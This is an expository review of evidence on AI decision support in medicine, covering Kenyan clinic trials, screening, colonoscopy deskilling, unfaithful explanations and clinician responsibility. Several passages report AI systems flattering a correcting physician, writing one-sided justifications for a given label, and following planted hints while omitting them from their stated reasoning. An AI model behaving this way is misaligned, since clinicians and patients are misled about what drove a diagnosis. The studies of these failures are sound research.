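An exchange from Everett and colleagues' trial shows that an AI's polite acceptance of a correction may add little. The AI stated that a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C). When a physician pointed out the error, the AI thanked the physician, agreed, and called it an important distinction, but the physician learned nothing about the patient from the reply.

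An invented case shows how this can happen over three rounds. A 58-year-old woman has been breathless for two days and has chest pain when she breathes in. Her temperature is 37.6 °C. The doctor thinks pneumonia is likely and puts the probability of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, at 10%. An LLM with access to the hospital record suggests pneumonia.

The doctor first asks why. She then points out that the patient has no fever and asks whether this could be an embolism. Finally, she asks what in the record counts for and against each diagnosis.

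| Round | Content of the reply | New information about the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia, because of fever, breathlessness and chest pain | No, it restates the output and gets the temperature wrong |
| 2 | An apology, and embolism moved to first place | No, it returns the doctor's own correction and suggestion |
| 3 | A letter recording a knee replacement three weeks ago, which the doctor had not read | Yes, once she has opened the letter and confirmed it |

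The first reply is still useful because it contains a mistake the doctor can check, which gives her a reason to trust the output less. The second reply should leave her estimate at 10%, because she already knew the temperature and the embolism was her idea. It looks like the most important moment in the exchange only because the leading diagnosis changes.

Only the third reply should change the doctor's estimate. Suppose recent surgery is three times as common in patients with an embolism as in similar patients without one. The odds of an embolism then rise from 0.11 to 0.33, and the probability from 10% to 25%. The doctor orders a scan of the lung arteries instead of waiting to see whether antibiotics work. If she had counted the second reply as a colleague's independent opinion, she might have made the same decision, but for a bad reason that would mislead her in the next case.

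None of these trials randomly assigned the number of rounds, so it is unknown how many are worth a doctor's time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians could choose whether to ask the AI further questions. Three of the 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 14 of the 43 in the second-opinion group asked none, and all 14 still changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis. Comparing physicians who asked no questions with those who asked more would be misleading, because doctors probably ask more when a case is difficult. A trial could instead randomly assign physicians to ask no questions, one question or several, include some wrong advice in each group, and measure how often a reply led them to recheck the patient's record.

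## Trials and records from patient care

AI support has helped clinicians find more disease and record better diagnoses in real patients, but there is much less evidence that patients end up healthier. Vignette experiments do not measure patients' health, and their deliberately planted errors draw attention to overreliance. In a Kenyan trial, however, clinicians' failure to fully follow good advice was a more common problem than overreliance.

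### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of AI Consult, an LLM-based tool, in clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who qualify with a three-year diploma, see the patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would carry it over to her next patient.

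AI Consult runs inside the electronic record, where GPT-4o checks the notes as the clinician fills them in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool, describes the display. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything. Each response includes an explanation of its colour and an action to consider.

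The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
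|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with hypertension | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (23.5%) | 23 of 132 (17.4%) |
| Tested for diabetes after being classed as at risk | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |

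The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this result was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

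The evidence for better diagnoses comes from expert ratings of the written records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a good rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The table shows no sign that the tool led clinicians to diagnose more hypertension.

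Korom and colleagues had found a similar pattern in nearly 40,000 visits to the same network. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But eight days later, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for that study and helped analyse it. It gave Penda technical support and computing credits for the tool, but did not help design or analyse the later trial.

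The trial began four days after the period covered by the earlier study, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already used the tool and may have kept good habits from it. That would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Where a better diagnosis gets lost

Several steps separate a better diagnosis from a healthier patient, and fewer patients reach each successive step. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom would have had a treatment failure without the tool.

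| Step | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| The tool prompts a better diagnosis | 50 |
| The clinician changes the treatment | 30 |
| The patient obtains the new treatment and takes it | 20 |
| Without it, the patient would have had a treatment failure within 14 days | 3 |
| The new treatment prevents the failure | 2 |

Fifty better diagnoses therefore reduce failures from 20 to 18. The Kenyan trial could not have detected such a change, because the researchers designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 146,000 patients, and more if it randomised clinicians rather than patients.

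The second step may fail because the new diagnosis leads to the same treatment. A more exact diagnosis of a viral infection doesn't change care if the patient needs only rest and fluids. Patients can also miss out on care that they should get. Fewer than a quarter of the Kenyan patients with newly diagnosed hypertension started treatment, and clinicians tested only about one in twenty of those they classed as at risk of diabetes. A tool that led to more correct diagnoses would have done little for these patients unless it also changed the care that followed.

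A follow-up call after two weeks also can't detect benefits that take years to appear, such as the strokes prevented by treating high blood pressure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her find it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started medication. If she had missed the murmur, the child would have gone home, and if he had then seemed well for two weeks, a trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

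The Kenyan result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, but it makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, at least in clinics like these, where regular audits already kept standards fairly high.

### Warnings that clinicians left unanswered

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice appropriate or mostly appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or somewhat unsafe in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow advice the panel had judged appropriate or mostly appropriate in at least 723 cases, and fully followed unsafe or somewhat unsafe advice in at most 42.

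Following only part of the advice can be sensible, as it was for some of the intensive care doctors who did this with sepsis recommendations. But the panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. That figure may be too low, since clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

Korom and colleagues show how much the setting affects whether clinicians act on an AI tool's alerts. They counted the visits "left in red", in which the tool's last response on some part of the record was still a red alert. For comparison, the tool also ran for a group of clinicians who could not see its responses. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

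Penda's staff found several practical reasons. The tool had become slow, and its advice sometimes arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Others had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions had also prompted clinicians for patient history they did not usually record, or for tests the clinics did not have. A better-written explanation would not have solved any of these problems.

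Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason clinicians often ignored parts of the advice.

A clinician can also turn an alert green by changing the notes without changing the care, and ranking clinicians by their alerts gives them a reason to do so. Outside physicians found that errors fell, which makes it less likely that changes to the notes alone explain the whole improvement, but those physicians also saw only the notes.

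The colours did carry information, as the physicians' ratings show. The figures include visits in which the clinician could not see the tool.

| Tool's final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

More than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis contained no diagnostic error, so leaving an alert unresolved was not always a mistake. A third of the visits with a green response on treatment still contained a treatment error. These figures are rough because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

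Ignoring alerts is easier to defend when the system is poor. Sánchez cites an external test in which a sepsis model that hospitals were already using had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. This means that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The share of alerts that are false can be roughly estimated from an AUC with some added assumptions. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the patients with sepsis also flags about a third of the others. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, only about one alert in 13 would be right. A high override rate is therefore evidence of underreliance only if most of the alerts were right, as they were in Kenya.

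The Kenyan records also indicate that acting on an alert can be harder than clinicians suggest in interviews. Most of the intensive care staff interviewed in Australia regarded the explanation in a deterioration alert as a prompt to review the patient. They were discussing a prototype, however, and reviewing the patient is harder when the alert arrives after the patient has left the room.

### More cancers found in breast screening

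There is better evidence of benefit in breast screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers does not help if some of them would never have caused harm, or if readers miss others that matter. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the results make a substantial increase with AI unlikely. With AI support, readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers might have appeared at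 a later screening or never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The results of MASAI and the British eye-tracking experiment can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Readers in the experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the AI system had missed, but such cancers are far rarer in real screening than in that test set. MASAI's readers may have relaxed too when the system marked nothing, but they still found a larger share of all cancers with AI support (80.5%) than without it (73.8%).

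### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who use AI to help spot abnormalities may become worse at spotting them without it. Researchers have studied this loss of skill, or deskilling, mainly in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

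AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen usually raises the adenoma detection rate. In one trial that Sánchez cites, the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because doctors found more small adenomas. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may bring extra cost and anxiety without preventing cancer. No long-term study has yet shown whether the software reduces deaths.

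Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations done before four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 with 648 done without AI in the months afterwards. During those months, the centres switched AI on or off according to the date of the examination. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

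Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male, and they came for somewhat different reasons. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination because it was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with the software on, which is also below the original 28.4%. This suggests that lost skill may not be the only reason for the decline. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI, which might change once they got used to working alone again.

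In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
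|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group differed significantly from its starting point afterwards. The inexperienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is misleading because three of its seven doctors did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. The rate among the other four barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%.

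The doctors may have lost some skill even though the change was not significant. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends from a fall, to about 23%, up to a rise, to about 31%, so it includes a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden any loss of unaided skill caused by AI.

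The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian outcome excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and Budzyń and colleagues found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination. Polish doctors could have missed more tiny adenomas even if Norwegian doctors did not miss more of the larger polyps.

Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can separate its effect from whatever else changed over the same months. With such a group, the calculation would be simple:

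**effect of AI = change among doctors who used it − change among doctors who did not**

Suppose detection fell from 28% to 22% in clinics with AI and from 28% to 24% in similar clinics without it. The AI would then account for only 2 of the 6 percentage points lost. A trial could go further and randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it.

If deskilling is real, it also affects how earlier trials should be read. Mori, the Polish study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that continuous use of AI may have harmed doctors' unaided performance in those trials. That would make the software's advantage look larger than it was. Trainees may respond differently from experienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors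 who had trained with AI, although the study was retrospective and included only six of them.

### When the operator decides what the model sees

In a reading experiment, every doctor sees the same image and therefore gets the same AI output. During a live ultrasound scan, the operator moves the probe and chooses which images to save. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that these choices also determine what the AI receives. Two operators can therefore scan the same nodule, a lump in the thyroid gland, and get different outputs.

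This seems to partly explain a disappointing result from a live experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The operators reportedly scored 69.8% before seeing the AI output and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to show how well the software works on thyroid nodules in general, but having 20 people scan each patient is a good way to find out how much the operator matters.

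Suppose a nodule has an irregular edge that is visible only from one angle. An operator who misses that angle saves an image with a smooth edge, and the model rates the nodule as low risk. She takes the rating as confirmation of her own view, although the model rated only the image she chose. The model would be least useful to the operators who most need help, because they give it the poorest images.

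Results from saved images can't reveal this problem. Li and Wang cite ThyNet, a model that achieved an AUC of 0.922 for telling benign from malignant nodules, compared with 0.839 for radiologists. The study also used a simulation to estimate how many biopsies the model could avoid. Analysing several images from each scan, as some newer systems do, may make the output depend less on the choice of a single image, but it would still miss any part of the nodule that the operator didn't scan.

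### What an accepted output leaves in the record

Hospital records cover many more patients than any experiment, and the clinicians in them aren't changing their behavior for researchers. But the records rarely show why a clinician accepted an output. Suppose an AI system suggests pneumonia to three doctors and all three record it. Their records look the same even if the first had already decided on pneumonia, the second had doubts but deferred to the system, and the third had a full waiting room and accepted the suggestion without reading it.

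A rejected output is just as ambiguous. Korom and colleagues note that a visit left in red could mean the clinician never saw the alert, saw it but did not read it, or read it and disagreed. Each calls for a different remedy, such as a faster system, fewer alerts or a more accurate model.

Besides the final decision, hospitals can record the provisional diagnosis doctors make before they see the AI's output, then check whether the output changed it. They can also record how quickly doctors dismiss an alert. A very short time can point to haste, since half a second is not enough to read three sentences. Hospitals can also run the system silently for some clinicians, as Penda did in Kenya, to measure how often their decisions match its advice when they haven't seen it. This comparison showed that the alerts at first had almost no influence, which Penda could not have learned only from the records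 of clinicians who saw them.

Even these methods are of limited use when the system raises no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper, that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If a doctor stops looking because the software marked nothing, and so misses a cancer, the incident report records the doctor's miss and does not mention the software. They do not measure how often this happens, but the breast screening readers who spent less time on unmarked images behaved much as they predict. Penda's system stores its green responses as well as its red ones, so its staff can at least find the visits in which a patient came to harm after a green response. A hospital that stores only alerts could not identify those visits.

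## Who is responsible when one component decides and another explains

A clinician may see an AI output and its explanation on one screen even though programs from different companies produced them. If the output is wrong and the explanation makes it convincing, several people have contributed to the mistake, and most of them saw only part of it. Patients can't hold software accountable, so the table lists the people and organisations behind each component.

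| Party | Controls | Can check | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the predictor | The model, its training and its threshold for a positive result | Error rates on test cases, overall and by group | The patient, or how a clinician will use the output |
| Developer of the explainer | What information the explainer receives and what instructions it follows | Whether the explanation changes when the predictor's reasons change | The inside of the predictor, if another company owns it |
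| Interface designer | What appears on the screen, in what order and with what labels | Whether users understand the display | Whether the output is right for this patient |
| Clinician | The decision | The patient, the record and further tests | What the predictor responded to |
| Hospital | Which system to buy, who uses it and how much time they have | Outputs against later diagnoses | Code and training data that the developer keeps private |
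| Suppliers of data and general-purpose models | Labels on training cases, and the version of an LLM | The quality of labels, and the LLM's general performance | The finished product and its patients |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, the researchers trained the predictor, wrote the explainer's instructions and designed the display. OpenAI supplied the explainer, GPT-4V. The training photographs came from 16 datasets.

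### How a harmless mole became a melanoma

One photograph in that experiment showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that looks irregular. The image classifier labelled it melanoma. The researchers' software sent GPT-4V the photograph, a statement that the image "is diagnosed as" melanoma, and a request for the reason. GPT-4V listed irregularities in the mole's symmetry, colour and border, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

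That description may well be accurate, since these moles are often asymmetrical. The mistake was to present the asymmetry as a reason to believe the label.

GPT-4V received no data from inside the classifier, such as gradients or a heat map. If the researchers had replaced the classifier with a coin toss that came up "melanoma", GPT-4V would have received the same request. Its explanation could therefore match the actual reasons for the classifier's output only by luck.

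The text was not an independent check on the diagnosis either. The instructions limited GPT-4V to giving reasons in favour of the label. It could leave out criteria that the photograph did not support, so an unusually short list might have been a faint warning, but it had no way to reject the label.

GPT-4V adds little by agreeing with a label it has already been given, just as an AI system adds little by agreeing with a doctor's diagnosis it has already seen. Suppose that GPT-4V, once told "melanoma", finds supporting features in 95% of real melanomas and in 80% of the harmless moles that the classifier mislabels as melanoma. Its list of features then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises a 50% probability of melanoma to 54%. Suppose a second model, which has not seen the label, diagnoses melanoma in 90% of the same melanomas and 30% of the same harmless moles. Its agreement has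 a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

Several people could have caught the error or made it easier to catch:

- The suppliers of the photographs could label irregular moles separately, so that developers can test a classifier on them.
- The classifier's developers knew that its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 85%. They could not know that this photograph was one of the errors, but they could check whether irregular moles caused more errors than others.
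- Whoever wrote the instructions could have asked GPT-4V for its own diagnosis before giving it the label, or for features that counted against melanoma. GPT-4V might still have been wrong, but a disagreement would have given the reader a reason to look again.
- The interface designer could have stated that a second program wrote the reasons after being told the diagnosis.
- A dermatologist could have recognised that harmless moles sometimes look like this, and could have arranged a biopsy if in doubt.
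- A hospital using the system could compare its outputs with biopsy results and find out how often this happens.

The people who saw the photograph were lay participants, who were badly placed to catch the error. They had just been taught the ABCDE rule for recognising melanoma, which covers features such as asymmetry and border, and GPT-4V was instructed to follow the same rule. A participant who carefully compared the text with the photograph would probably have found that they matched.

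Expert ratings of the explanations would not have exposed the problem either. Three dermatologists scored how accurately each explanation described the photograph and how useful it was for diagnosis, and they gave good scores to some explanations of wrong predictions. Both scores compare the text with the skin, so neither measures faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the prediction was made.

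Rizzo and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy an opaque model, however accurate, without an explanation mechanism. A hospital could nominally meet that requirement with text like GPT-4V's. Before buying such a system, the hospital should ask what information the explainer receives from the predictor.

### Right or wrong, faithful or not

Who can repair a failure depends on whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation was faithful. Suppose a melanoma classifier sometimes responds to a mole's border and sometimes to the ink doctors use to mark a mole before removing it.

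| Prediction | Explanation | What the clinician sees | What goes wrong | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful: the model used the border, and the text cites the border | A melanoma and a reason she can check | Little, unless she counts a border she had already noticed as new evidence | The clinician |
| Right | Unfaithful: the model used the ink, but the text cites the border | A melanoma and a reason she can check | This patient gets the right care, but the model may miss the next melanoma if it has no ink | The predictor's developer, by testing images with the ink removed |
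| Wrong | Faithful: the model used the ink, and the text cites the ink | An absurd reason | A false alarm that she can reject | The clinician at once, and the predictor's developer by retraining the model |
| Wrong | Unfaithful: the model used the ink, but the text cites the border | A convincing case for melanoma | A false alarm with no visible reason for doubt | Both developers, once biopsy results reveal the pattern |

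A hospital that audits accuracy will eventually find both kinds of false alarm, but it won't find the correct predictions that depend on ink, because they count as successes.

A faithful explanation would not always keep a false alarm from misleading the clinician. If the classifier had misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma because of its irregular border, a faithful explanation would cite the border and be just as persuasive as an unfaithful one. This may have happened with the mole in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers do not report which features the classifier responded to, so GPT-4V may have named the right ones by coincidence. If so, a more faithful explainer would have made no difference, and the remedy would have been a classifier that handled irregular moles better.

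### When one model gives both the answer and the reasons

A clinician who consults an LLM usually gets the answer and the reasons from the same model. Those reasons have a better chance of being faithful than GPT-4V's did. If the model writes its reasoning first, it uses that reasoning as part of the input when it produces the answer. But something else in the prompt may still determine the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

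In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning a model states drives its answer. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and recorded each model's reasoning. Then, for one step at a time, they blanked out the part of the question that the step relied on and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, and the researchers conclude that the stated steps often do not drive it.

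The 10% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If fever, cough and a shadow on the X-ray all indicate pneumonia, removing the cough will not change the answer, even if the model used all three. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers before the deletions, and its overall accuracy fell by two points after them.

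Their experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a hint to each question that named one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time, although they answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. Only the hint had changed, so an explanation that left it out omitted the main cause of the answer. Another irrelevant cue, always putting the right answer in the same position in the example questions, had little effect.

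A referral letter that mentions "probable melanoma" could act like a hint. The LLM might answer "melanoma" because of the letter but cite the lesion's border and colour, and the doctor would mistake the letter's opinion for an independent second opinion.

Research from 2025 had already raised this concern. Afolabi and colleagues describe MedOmni-45°, a benchmark that exposed medical LLMs to seven kinds of hint and scored them on accuracy, resistance to misleading hints, and whether they acknowledged the hints. No model did well on all three measures. Both studies tested models on questions rather than patients, and newer models may behave differently.

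A correct answer does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates this with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle finding in the electrocardiogram. The paper tested models on 150 exam questions and reports that a model can construct reasoning to fit its answer even when its answers are consistent and other models agree. A doctor therefore can't establish faithfulness by asking a model twice or by consulting a second chatbot.

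*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and argues that measuring it requires changing the input to see whether the answer changes.

That affects what we can fairly expect of each party. An LLM's supplier can run thousands of such tests before release, and a hospital can repeat them with its own referral letters. A doctor in clinic might manage one, by deleting the suggested diagnosis and asking again in a new conversation.

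### Four kinds of responsibility

No patients took part in the experiment, so to see who would answer for the mistake in practice, suppose a family doctor uses the same system. She reads the output and the reasons, tells her patient that he probably has melanoma, and refers him to have the mole removed. The laboratory finds that the mole was harmless, but by then the patient has a scar and has spent two weeks afraid.

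Causal responsibility means having contributed to what happened. The classifier, GPT-4V, the instructions, the doctor and, in a sense, the camera all contributed. Identifying these causes helps people work out what to fix, but not whom to blame.

Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. It usually requires some control over the event and some way of knowing what might go wrong. The classifier therefore can't be morally responsible, although it started the sequence.

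Professional responsibility comes with a role. A doctor must examine the mole and be honest with the patient, and colleagues or a licensing body can hold her to that standard even if the patient is not harmed. A court or regulator can impose legal responsibility, for example by ordering compensation, even on a company that did nothing morally wrong.

Hildt links explainability to accountability through knowledge. Someone who receives an unexplained output can only choose whether to rely on it, which falls short of a well-informed decision. An explanation like GPT-4V's may be worse than none in this respect, because the doctor believes she knows why the system flagged the mole.

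### Who should answer for the mole

On one view, the clinician remains fully responsible, because she makes the decision and could have made a different one. The medical profession leans this way. In May, the Digital Medicine Society (2026) held a working session with the American Medical Association to state physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities". According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the resulting framework keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals and circumstances. The advantage for patients is that one identifiable person has to answer their questions.

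The view works well for part of the mole case. The doctor could see the mole, and she should know that some irregular moles are harmless. She could have told the patient that the diagnosis was uncertain until the laboratory had examined the mole. If she presented a suspicion as a finding, that was her mistake, regardless of what the screen showed.

But she had no way of knowing that the program that wrote the reasons had been given the answer first. Doctors also rely on laboratory results, and few people would blame a doctor if a laboratory swapped two blood samples without her knowledge. Holding her responsible for the misleading text would also leave the people who could correct it with little reason to do so.

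A second view divides responsibility according to what each party controlled and could have known. The predictor's developers would answer for how they tested it on irregular moles, whoever wrote the instructions for requesting a one-sided case, and the hospital for buying the system without asking how it produced explanations. The doctor would still answer for what she told the patient.

This fits the facts better, but it can leave the patient worse off. If six parties share responsibility, each can blame the other five, and the patient may not know that most of them exist. A hospital can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance who tests what, and by naming one person who must answer the patient's questions and trace the fault, whether or not that person caused it.

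According to a third view, nobody can fairly be held responsible. The developers did not program the error, because the classifier learned its rules from photographs, and the doctor could not inspect those rules. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

There may be nobody to blame for the wrong label if the developers tested the classifier properly and published its error rate. A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 85% will mislabel some moles even if its developers did everything well, just as a good blood test gives some false positives.

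The responsibility gap, if there is one, covers the classifier's prediction but not GPT-4V's explanation. Anyone who read GPT-4V's instructions could have predicted that it would produce an argument for melanoma whenever the classifier wrongly predicted melanoma. A person chose those instructions and could have changed them in minutes. That choice was legitimate in an experiment meant to study how people respond to such explanations, but it would be hard to excuse in a clinic.

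Shared responsibility therefore seems the most defensible of the three views, provided that the patient has one place to turn. Even when no one is to blame for an error, someone still has to tell the patient what happened and pass the case to the developers.

### Does a clinician improve the final decision?

All three views keep the clinician as the final check. In August 2026, an opinion article in JAMA, which the AMA publishes, questioned whether clinicians should have that role. Ezekiel Emanuel (an oncologist and former White House adviser), Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reviewed studies published since January 2024 and argued that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some or many such tasks by 2030.

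The article's central claim, quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), is that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". Emanuel told the same publication that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

The arithmetic supports him under some assumptions. Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 outputs, corrects 80% of the wrong ones and overrules 1% of the right ones.

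| AI accuracy | Wrong outputs | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Net effect of her review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 710 fewer errors |
| 99% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 19 more errors |
| 99.9% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 92 more errors |

In this example, her review starts to do harm when the AI is right more than about 98.8% of the time. This assumes that she does not become more reluctant to overrule the AI as it improves, and that all errors are equally serious. If the eight errors she corrects are fatal drug doses and the 100 she adds are unnecessary blood tests, patients are better off with her review.

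Clinicians have also failed to make good use of much less accurate systems. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians using the skin model did far worse than the model alone. Hildt describes a Danish system that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase how many arrests dispatchers recognised. The system did not explain its alerts and raised many false alarms, so dispatchers may have learned to ignore it. Letting it send ambulances by itself would have caught more arrests but also sent more crews to people who did not need them.

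The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejects the article's conclusion. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objects that many of the studies were simulations, not blinded trials, and that some do not support the thesis. He also argues that the article defines medicine too narrowly. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he says that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine.

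The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says clinical practice must change as technology changes. According to TechTarget, the framework does not aim to preserve every task physicians now perform. It gives physicians five responsibilities, including maintaining patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, and helping decide which tasks must remain under human oversight.

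Both sides have interests in the outcome. The AMA represents physicians. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that treats patients online with AI, and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a middle position. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives well-organised facts, and that doctors sometimes interfere with it. But he thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler, writing in JAMA, neglect what else physicians do. He compares physicians to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they had always done more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen does not cause deaths. Wachter published their response in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026).

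The two authors rely heavily on a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. AI questioned the patients and recommended treatment, and the physicians' recommendations were rated worse than the AI's, even though the physicians could see what the AI had recommended. Real visits are better evidence than a vignette, but the setting was narrow. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what appears to be the same study, notes that it covered mainly respiratory and urinary complaints and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged the recommendations were also not blinded. A clinic would still need someone to treat the patients for whom the AI made no recommendation.

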